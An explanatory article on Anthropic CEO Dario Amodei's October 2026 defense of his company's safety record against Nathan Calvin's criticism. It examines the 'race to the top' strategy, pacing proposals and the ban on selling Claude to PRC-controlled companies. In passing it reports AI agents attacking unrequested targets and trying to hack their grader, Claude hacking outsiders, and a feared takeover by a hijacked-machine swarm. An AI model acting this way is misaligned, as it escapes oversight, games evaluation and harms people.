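# Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's October 2026 defense of the company's safety record and its policy on sales to China

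## What Amodei said in October 2026, and what he was answering

On October 21, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long post on X defending the company's safety record. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year and asked, in effect, what sort of company does them. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One was refusing to sell to companies controlled from China.

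Anthropic makes Claude, an AI assistant that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks on a computer. Tarun Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Anthropic was a "leading frontier AI model developer" and the fourth most valuable private company in the world. Frontier companies build AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, and Amodei and Calvin disagree in large part about whether a company that worries about the dangers of AI should be one of them.

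Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left over differences about safety. According to Fortune (2025), the wish for more scrutiny and stronger safeguards was central to Anthropic's founding in 2021. But Amodei has also said that his group at OpenAI believed models would keep improving almost indefinitely as developers gave them more computing power. People who hold both views expect someone to build very powerful AI soon, and they have a reason to want to build it themselves.

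Much of Calvin's job is to watch such companies. Amodei began his reply by thanking Calvin and calling himself a fan of Calvin's "investigative work" on behalf of AI safety. He added that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism basically every day. Although the two were quarreling, both say that advanced AI is dangerous.

They are concerned with two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is people using an AI model to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control is AI systems causing harm by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. A filter that stops Claude from answering someone who wants to poison people helps prevent misuse, but it does little to stop a model from breaking into computers without being told to.

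### From the leaked bill to Amodei's reply

The exchange came at the end of a busy six weeks. On September 12, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. He argued that if a slowdown gave researchers even a year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before models reached critical levels of capability, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal. He set out the idea in an essay on "pacing" the frontier. On September 29, President Trump announced an accord among the top AI companies. According to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026), many of the executives gathered in Washington had called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents had "gone rogue".

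On Friday, October 16, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, highlighted a provision that would let the government block a model that imminently threatened more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates focused more on how difficult that power would be to use and on the bill's preemption of state law, under which federal rules would override state rules on the same matter.

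The leaked draft was badly received. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, already put forward by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim wrote that the leak hurt Anthropic in particular because its people had argued for years that leading in AI would give them influence in Washington, which they would use to press for rules equal to catastrophic risks. To Hashim, the draft read like business interests winning out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that advocates were "viscerally angry", and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company with a long-standing reputation for promoting safety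 that now "found itself on the defensive".

The first substantial answer came from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced much of it. Cimino said that Anthropic had been advocating a set of policy ideas for months, that federal policymakers wanted to see what those ideas would look like as a bill, and that his team had drafted one for a small number of congressional offices. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, including the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay, partly because those were so new that the team was still working out whether they could become law. He then went through the main criticisms, agreed that parts of the draft could be better, and promised new wording on preemption.

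Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, found this inadequate. He objected that people in Washington take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for, so saying afterwards that one would have liked more hardly helps. In his view, Cimino was offering marginal fixes and had not acknowledged what was wrong with sending out such a draft in the first place.

Calvin made much the same complaint on October 19, writing that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, took the core of Calvin's challenge to be the question of what Anthropic even is. By then the bill was one of several pieces of evidence in the dispute.

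Amodei posted his reply, a long post on X, early on Wednesday, October 21. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*, published the same day, that it had more than 800,000 views. When Amodei wrote a long post on X in August, Fortune (2026) called it unusual for a man who generally stays away from social media. He had already made part of the October argument in that post, where he pointed out that Anthropic had favored policies that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage.

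### The two lists

Calvin's nine items, in shortened form, were these:

1. Anthropic has set up an in-house team to design its own chips.
2. It has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends massive amounts of computing power internally on speeding up AI research.
5. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.
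6. It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on models in use only inside the company.
7. It wrote to Congress, and later walked the letter back, that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders came from misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals".
8. It commented, after a White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It shared a draft bill that would preempt significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the executive branch to block a model.

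The accord in item 8 is probably the one Trump announced on September 29. Items 1 to 4 are about how fast and at what scale Anthropic builds. Items 5 and 6 are about the rules it sets for itself, and the last three are about what it has told lawmakers and the public. Amodei's answer closely follows these three groups, though Calvin did not group the items this way.

Amodei's own list covers the same year. In the order in which Mowshowitz summarized it, it runs:

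1. Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and in other state laws.
2. It puts very strict safeguards on its models against biological weapons work.
3. It held back its Mythos-class models, which are strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, from February until June.
4. It published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
5. It clashed with the Department of War in February 2026.
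6. It supports export controls, the government rules on what technology may go to which countries.
7. It does not sell to PRC-controlled companies, meaning those owned or controlled from the People's Republic of China, wherever they have their registered office.
8. It publishes extensive reports on its models and their risks.
9. It has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

The February clash ended with Trump ordering the federal government to stop working with Anthropic and accusing the company of endangering troops. Amodei responded in a CBS News interview that Anthropic was patriotic and had been the first AI company to serve the defense community in a classified setting (Fortune, 2026). Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to fund addressing AI impact on workers*, covered the new share pledge on October 19, the day of Calvin's post, and noted that the company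 was preparing for a possible public share sale.

The lists also overlap in Amodei's fourth item and Calvin's ninth. Cimino traced the leaked bill to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework that Anthropic had published. Amodei counts the framework's ideas as a stand for safety that required sacrifice, while Calvin counts the attempt to write them into law as evidence against the company. Both men could be right if the bill was a weak enough version of those ideas.

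### How the argument works

Amodei began by acknowledging that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, but wrote that he disagreed with the "thrust" of the post. His case against it has four parts.

Amodei first argued that much of what Calvin criticizes follows from a strategy Anthropic has held for many years, which he calls the "race to the top". The idea is that a company builds advanced AI, shows that it can be done responsibly, and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He wrote that, as he had learned repeatedly, the strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier.

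Amodei then wrote that the things Anthropic did in the past year that were good for safety and commercially costly "far outweigh" Calvin's list. The cost is meant to answer a suspicion about motive, since any company can praise safety when it loses no money by doing so. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also acknowledged that a determined critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the nine actions.

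He then disputed some of Calvin's items outright. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei regards items 1 to 4 (the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude to speed up research) as ordinary business and says they predate his call to pace the frontier. He defends items 5 and 6, the changes to the company's safety policies, as necessary for flexibility.

On the remaining items, 7 to 9 (the letter, the remark about second place and the draft bill), Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled things better, and he took responsibility. In his summary, Mowshowitz also understood him to mean that a company making many hard decisions will get some wrong, and that the right number of errors is not zero.

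Amodei's defense depends much more on the strategy than on the concessions. The concessions do little to weaken it, because a record can contain three blunders and still be good. Buying $500 billion worth of computing power is ordinary business for a frontier company, but calling it ordinary answers Calvin only if Anthropic ought to be a frontier company. A reader who rejects the race to the top will still see items 1 to 4 as the heart of the complaint. The point about dates answers only the charge that Amodei called for a slowdown and then sped up. It doesn't settle what Anthropic should do with its chips and contracts now that he has called for one.

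Amodei's answer also doesn't quite match the question. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic is, and Amodei replied by weighing two lists of its actions against each other. There is no common unit for comparing a delayed product with a weakened safety commitment, and "far outweigh" is Amodei's judgment of his own company. That judgment may be sound, but checking it requires going through the items.

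### The Fox News headline

Many people will have seen the story on Fox News, which covered it in a live blog on the morning of October 21. The headline of Mack (2026), *Anthropic CEO defends record on safety, sales to China*, could mean that Amodei defended his company's record on both safety and the question of selling to China, or that Anthropic sells to China and Amodei defended the sales. The photo caption encourages the second reading by describing Amodei as "under scrutiny for deals with China" and calling this a national security issue.

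Amodei's post supports only the first reading. It describes sales to China as business that Anthropic turns away, and he counts the lost revenue among the costs of putting safety first. Constantin, writing about the post the same day, reported that Anthropic had "turned away PRC-controlled firms". The headline, the caption and the blog's summary name no deal, Chinese customer or product, and the summary is about Congress and AI regulation ahead of the midterm elections.

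Beijing had the opposite complaint. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry criticized Amodei in mid-September for urging the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. Whether Anthropic's restrictions work, or whether they serve its commercial interests, may well deserve scrutiny, but those questions are separate from the subject of "deals with China".

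Fox's captions were imprecise in the same way a day later. *AI's future hinges on public safety concern, cybersecurity, regulatory work in Congress* (Mack, 2026), the live blog for October 22, carried a photo caption that described Amodei as warning of the dangers of AI while "funding campaigns against overregulation". That description is hard to reconcile with a post that put Anthropic's part in passing a state AI safety law first.

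## The argument that a safer company must lead the field

In the month after his exchange with Calvin, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in a "race to the top", Anthropic sets an example and competition for employees and customers pushes other companies to follow it. He said the strategy isn't a hurry to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He described three ways it works. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them. Talented people like to work somewhere responsible, so rivals who want to hire them have to match Anthropic's practices. Detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee the industry. By his own standard, the strategy succeeds if the total risk from AI, counting every company's models, is lower than it would have been had Anthropic never existed.

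That standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. It also assumes that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier, which *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) calls the first half of the company's founding thesis. Anyone who thinks governments could simply stop the technology will reject that assumption, but Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

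With that assumption granted, the argument still needs four premises. Amodei has not set them out as a list, but his case fails if any one of them is false:

1. Rivals and lawmakers copy good safety practice once a company shows that it works.
2. They copy a company at the front more readily than a company behind it.
3. The world gains more from this copying than it loses by having another strong competitor speed up the race.
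4. The company at the front will slow down when the danger requires it.

### Whether others copy Anthropic

The best documented case is the safety framework, a public document in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic described its policy as the first of its kind and welcomed commitments from more than 16 frontier companies to follow such plans. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, then required the largest developers to publish a framework. Amodei's account predicts this order, in which one company adopts a practice, its closest rivals follow, many others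 join them, and a law then requires it.

But the same order would appear if governments had pushed every company in the same direction and Anthropic had moved fastest. Dubach suggests that OpenAI and DeepMind may have developed their documents, which share structural features with Anthropic's, in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. Governments did apply pressure at the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies made their commitments and the British and South Korean hosts wanted frameworks published in time for the Paris summit. OpenAI's document is harder to explain this way, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and no law required it, though governments had begun asking companies for such policies that autumn.

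The two explanations can both be partly right. A government that wants companies to publish safety plans needs some idea of what a plan looks like, and a company that has already written one can provide an example. If that is what happened, Anthropic influenced what the frameworks contain more than whether they exist. That would still be an achievement, though a smaller one than Amodei's account suggests.

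Better evidence would be a practice that rivals adopted without a government asking them to, and Amodei offers his account of recruitment as such evidence. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this mechanism and thought its effects were usually good, but worried that candidates may cite a practice because they are expected to, since they have to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there. The rival then gets a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. Amodei is also the only source for this account, and he doesn't name the practices or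 the companies.

The timing is clearer in a newer case. In the September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and in October it announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In mid-November, about two months after Anthropic's pledge, its closest rival, OpenAI, announced similar agreements with four outside groups, including METR. OpenAI's arrangement differs in that the evaluators work within an agreed scope and the company can ask them to delay publication.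 The White House was again involved in the interval, through the accord of September 29, which recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

Rivals have been less eager to copy Anthropic's practices when those practices lose customers. According to Constantin, Amodei said in his October post that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by pointing to its strict safeguards on biology. He offered this as proof that the safeguards put Anthropic at a disadvantage. It is also evidence against the race to the top, at least on this practice, since rivals used Anthropic's caution as a selling point for their own products. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI similarly stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to support them. Dubach's explanation is that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue.

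Dubach also suggests judging the strategy by comparing how fast new capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. If the practices spread faster, the strategy is working. On the evidence up to May 2026, Dubach thought capabilities were spreading faster. Later evidence also suggests this. Constantin reported that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of that class. Safety frameworks took two years to get from Anthropic's first version to a California statute. The embedded evaluators, which took two months to spread, are the best counterexample, but it is too early to tell whether they will prove typical.

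### Leading and keeping up

In October, Amodei argued that a company at the frontier has an advantage in getting others to copy it. He put this so strongly that Constantin reported the strategy as working only there. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei rejected that stronger version, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

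The remark that "you can't do safety from second place", the eighth item on Calvin's list, goes much further. Calvin did not say who made the remark. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence prompted it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that the commitments are voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), writing more critically in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction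 to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Taken literally, the comment fits neither the accord nor Amodei's footnote. Every signatory to the accord made the same commitments, whether or not it leads the field, and a company in third place can hire an auditor. If only the leading company could be safe, most of the signatories would have just promised something they couldn't deliver.

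Still, a weaker argument behind the comment deserves an answer. On this view, a company that falls behind gradually loses the means to be useful, because it has less money, worse models to study, and less influence in Washington. According to Dubach, frontier status lets Anthropic publish practices that others notice, hire the best alignment researchers, and speak credibly on policy.

Most of these advantages seem to come from being close to the front, and it's not obvious that being first adds much. A company a few months behind has models nearly as capable as the leader's, and can use them to look for ways models misbehave, test ways to control a model it doesn't trust, or write up the case that a system is safe. Good researchers might well join it. Anthropic once treated being ahead as something to avoid, at least in public. When it began releasing Claude in 2023, it said it had waited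 until the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems was smaller.

Leading the field probably helps a company most in politics, since legislators are more likely to listen to the biggest companies. But Hashim feared that the draft bill Anthropic circulated could block stronger regulation later, at a moment when Congress seemed unusually open to it. If lawmakers do defer to the leading company, a weak proposal from that company does more damage than the same proposal from anyone else. Similarly, people who believe that the rest of the industry copies Anthropic should be especially worried by Calvin's sixth item, the weaker compliance framework.

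There is fair support for the claim that a company needs to be near the frontier, but much less for the claim that it needs to lead. Mowshowitz uses Amodei's own footnote to argue that a company can race to the top from second place or from a tie for first. The remaining argument for leading is the extra influence it brings, which Amodei says is large but does not quantify.

### What leading costs

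Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this argument, because being ahead gives a company more influence to get others to raise their standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as running two races at once, a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and drawing other companies into both by its example.

Calvin's first four items, from the chip team to the spending on automated research, are about the faster of those races. Calvin didn't say how many years the $500 billion in computing deals would cover. Dubach counted commitments of roughly $78 billion through 2028, including a $50 billion data-center deal with Fluidstack and $11 billion for Project Rainier, which is built around Amazon. Calvin's total is more than six times as large. The two may not be counting the same things, but their totals point to growing commitments. Commitments on this scale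 also make it harder to change course later, because the company needs revenue to pay for them. Dubach similarly argues that Anthropic's own revenue forecasts, of $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, make a retreat harder.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. The estimate is for August, and the equivalent for February was under 1%. Both the work and the ratings behind the estimate involve the company's own models, which is an obvious weakness. Cirrone and Hagstrom (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude leads more than a quarter of company's artificial intelligence R&D*, reported the company's qualification that Claude still works under human guidance and supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research runs unattended. Nor does it mean that Claude is responsible for a quarter of the progress, since some tasks matter far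 more than others. But even though the measure is rough, such a large rise in six months probably reflects a real change.

The internal spending on research is closely related. Anthropic uses this computing power to develop its next model sooner rather than to serve customers.

Amodei replied that all four items are ordinary business and predate his call for pacing. That is reasonable for the chips and the contracts, because a company can't train frontier models without an enormous supply of computing power, and its competitors are buying as much as they can. Counting items 1 and 2 as separate offenses would count Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier twice.

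The reply works less well for automated research, because it is difficult to treat items 3 and 4 as ordinary business while holding the view Amodei had set out five weeks earlier, in his September essay. He gave two reasons there for having changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, a model helps to produce a better model, which is then more help in producing the next one. Amodei wrote that the process was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies must pursue it very carefully "if at all".

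The point about dates is only narrowly correct, because the 26% figure is for August and the essay appeared in September. Nearly all of the rise came in the preceding six months, which include the summer that alarmed him. By November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. Such a limit may still allow a model to lead a quarter of the work under human supervision, so he hasn't contradicted himself. But he is now asking Congress to regulate the most extreme form of an activity that he described in October as normal.

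Whether this speed does harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If other companies would have reached the same point at the same time, Anthropic's presence does little harm and any good it does is a bonus. This is the strongest argument for joining the race, but it weakens as the company moves up the field. A company in fifth place can plausibly say that the others would carry on without it, but the leader can say so with less confidence because it is setting the pace. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time of the September essay, with two profitable quarters behind it and a public share sale ahead.

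The argument for leading depends on other companies watching the leader closely and doing what it does. But if they follow its safety practices, they presumably follow its research spending as well, so the same influence that makes Anthropic's good example valuable makes its speed more harmful. Amodei could resolve this conflict by showing that rivals respond much more strongly to Anthropic's safety practices than to its speed. His recruitment story suggests how they might respond to good practice, but he offers nothing comparable on how they respond to falling behind.

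### The people who think careful practice isn't enough

Some of the harshest criticism has come from people who build these models. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quoted Coxon's central charge that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but privately admit they are afraid.

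The race to the top depends on Anthropic being noticeably better than its rivals, so that they have something to copy. Coxon's charge challenges that premise. Having worked at both Anthropic and a rival, Coxon thought any difference between them mattered less than where both were heading. This is one person's judgment, and it comes from a pretraining researcher, who sees the part of the race that moves fastest. But two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with a good part of it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger granted that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

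Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said developers continue in spite of such beliefs because they have commercial incentives and fear that less responsible companies might get there first. He was describing AI developers in general, but the second motive is close to Anthropic's founding thesis. Every company can believe it is more responsible than some other company, and if they all act on that belief, they create the race that each gives as its reason for taking part.

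Hubinger's remark about the missing plan points to an assumption behind the third premise. Amodei believes that the risks depend mostly on how companies build AI. In his view, safeguards determine whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack, and people's ability to keep control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, inspect it and hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that well-built AI will be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI. Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory and agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but expects the problems to become too great for operational excellence to solve. In that case, even the "top" that Anthropic is racing toward is "woefully inadequate".

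Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds a more extreme view. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone dies, whichever company builds it. On that view, a careful leader has no value, because the kind of care now available would not change the result, and a company that makes the race look respectable may do harm. Amodei answers that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

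This is the deepest disagreement in the dispute, and Anthropic's record can't settle it. People who think the problem is hard but manageable will want the most careful company to have as much influence as possible, while those who agree with Soares will find that influence alarming and could read about all nine of Amodei's costly decisions without changing their minds.

### Whether the leader would slow down

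The last premise should matter to both camps, because a company that means to be careful at the critical moment has to be willing to slow down when that moment comes, and Amodei says it has come. In the September essay, he said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when others called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behavior. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers could use the extra time to study that behavior.

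Amodei's second reason for changing his mind, after recursive self-improvement, was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

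He proposed a three-step plan. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Pacing, as he defines it, means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. It doesn't require halting training.

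In September, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They make it possible to check whether a company has slowed down, which any agreement would need, but the slowdown itself was to come from agreements with other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also means the plan doesn't test whether Anthropic would accept a loss. In the third version of its safety policy, the company had dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own.

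Anthropic has a good reason not to stop alone. In his October post, Amodei estimated that delaying the Mythos models had used up much of a lead of several months. If a company that is a few months ahead stops, its rivals pass it within months and the frontier moves on at their speed, so it can't give the world the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. This is a reply to people who want Anthropic simply to stop, but it also makes the lead less valuable. One of the more attractive arguments for having a careful company in front is that it could use its lead to give the world more time, and on Amodei's own figures that would be a few months.

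The lead would then be most useful as a bargaining position, and some rivals have been receptive. Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman agreed on the need to slow down. An essay by the head of a minor laboratory would probably not have had the same reception. In November, Amodei went further and published an outline of a federal law that would include the speed limit on self-improvement and a provision for pacing the frontier. He also described voluntary steps toward the same rules, which he said Anthropic hoped to formalize over time.

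Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the leading company's direction. A slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leader. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators similarly suspected both leading companies of using their warnings to seek public favor and set the terms of their own safety rules. Amodei's plan gives governments a large role, and its evaluators are supposed to be independent. But until a law passes, the companies decide how fast to go, and by Amodei's own account the leading company has the most influence over the others.

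## Refusing to sell Claude to Chinese-controlled companies

The refusal to sell to PRC-controlled companies is one of the easiest of the nine decisions on Amodei's list to examine, because Anthropic published it as a rule more than a year before the exchange with Calvin. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to adopt such a rule and is still the only one, that the rule cost it significant business in the short term, and that the rule helps keep powerful AI away from China's military and intelligence services. The first two claims are fairly well supported. The third is much harder to support, mainly because Chinese companies now release very capable models of their own for free.

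### What the rule covers

Before September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea already had no direct access to Claude, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in another country and buy Claude there. Anthropic closed that route on September 4 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Since then Anthropic has barred any organization that is controlled, through its ownership, from a place where Claude isn't available, wherever the organization operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place.

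The policy bars companies under Chinese control. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it, almost correctly, as a ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership, which is the clearest form of control but not the only one. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) gave no percentage and summarized the current terms as barring companies in which people or organizations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly. The terms also exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and those companies' employees, even if they work abroad.

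Anthropic lists the places where people may use Claude and treats everywhere else as unsupported. The list, in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China or Hong Kong. Anthropic therefore treats a parent company in Hong Kong the same way as one in Beijing.

Anthropic included subsidiaries in third countries because, it argued, companies under Chinese control can be forced by law to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they are based and however good their staff's intentions. It feared that such companies would use Claude to build products that would eventually serve China's military. It also feared that they would train their own models on Claude's outputs to acquire some of its abilities, a technique called distillation, and then compete worldwide with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its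 allies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so by its own account the rule protects its business as well as national security.

Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Singapore is a supported country, but the rule bars the firm because the Beijing company's stake is above 50%. Putting a holding company in between shouldn't get around the rule. If the Beijing company owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of the Singapore firm, its share of the firm's profits would be only 36%, but it could still outvote the other owners at both levels.

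If the Beijing company owns 40%, whether the Singapore firm may buy Claude depends on who owns the rest. If a single Japanese company holds the other 60%, it can outvote the Beijing company, and the Singapore firm may buy Claude. But 40% can be enough for control if thousands of small investors hold the remainder, or if the Beijing company's shares carry extra votes. The announcement gives no method for deciding such cases, which leaves them to Anthropic's judgment.

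A German reseller can't pass Claude on to Chinese customers, even if the reseller itself isn't Chinese-controlled. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires a customer's own users to comply with the policy on supported regions too, and forbids reselling Claude without approval. Anthropic can ask the reseller to help verify who it is and how it uses the service, and can suspend its access if a user breaks the rules. This part of the rule is clear but probably the hardest to enforce, because Anthropic deals with the reseller and may know very little about the reseller's customers.

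The rule was briefly in the news again in November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), whose headline announced tougher rules for Russian companies, reported that Anthropic would block organizations under Russian control from November 12, including those that use Claude through cloud platforms. Meduza compared the May and November versions of the list of supported regions and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had described most of the November changes as clarifications of existing rules. The company published the changes on October 8, before Calvin's post, so it did not adopt or toughen the rule in reply to him.

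### Whether Anthropic is the only one

The announcement was new in restricting customers by who owns them instead of where they are. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described it as the first public move by a major US AI company to block organizations because of foreign ownership. Semafor called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, which is an overstatement, since OpenAI had cut off access from China in 2024.

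A company that screens customers only by location will sell to the Singapore subsidiary, while Anthropic won't. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI has the same prohibition as Anthropic on customers *located* in countries that Washington considers adversaries. It has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that from November 20, services that give their users direct access to OpenAI's models would need OpenAI's approval. That should hinder unauthorized resellers, but it checks the intermediary rather than who owns the final customer.

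The claim that Anthropic is the only frontier AI company to restrict such sales comes mainly from Anthropic itself. Amodei called it the "only frontier AI company" to do so in an earlier statement on American AI leadership, and Chhabra repeated the claim to the Senate in December 2025. The claim seems correct based on what is known about OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

By Amodei's own account, no other company had copied the rule thirteen months after Anthropic announced it. The rule may still be right, but it is an odd thing for him to boast about if the race to the top depends on other companies copying Anthropic. The lack of imitators also fits the pattern in which rivals are slower to adopt practices that lose them customers.

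### What the refusal costs

Anthropic has described the loss only in broad terms, with Amodei writing of "significant short-term revenue". TRT World put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI*, which covered Amodei's statement on the dispute with the Department of War, used a similar figure in its headline.

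When Anthropic announced the rule, its annualized revenue was a little over $5 billion. A loss of $300 million, for example, would have been about 6% of that, a share few businesses would give up lightly. The same amount is just over 1% of the $26 billion that Anthropic forecast for 2026. The loss has presumably grown, since demand for Claude has grown nearly everywhere, but nobody has published a newer estimate.

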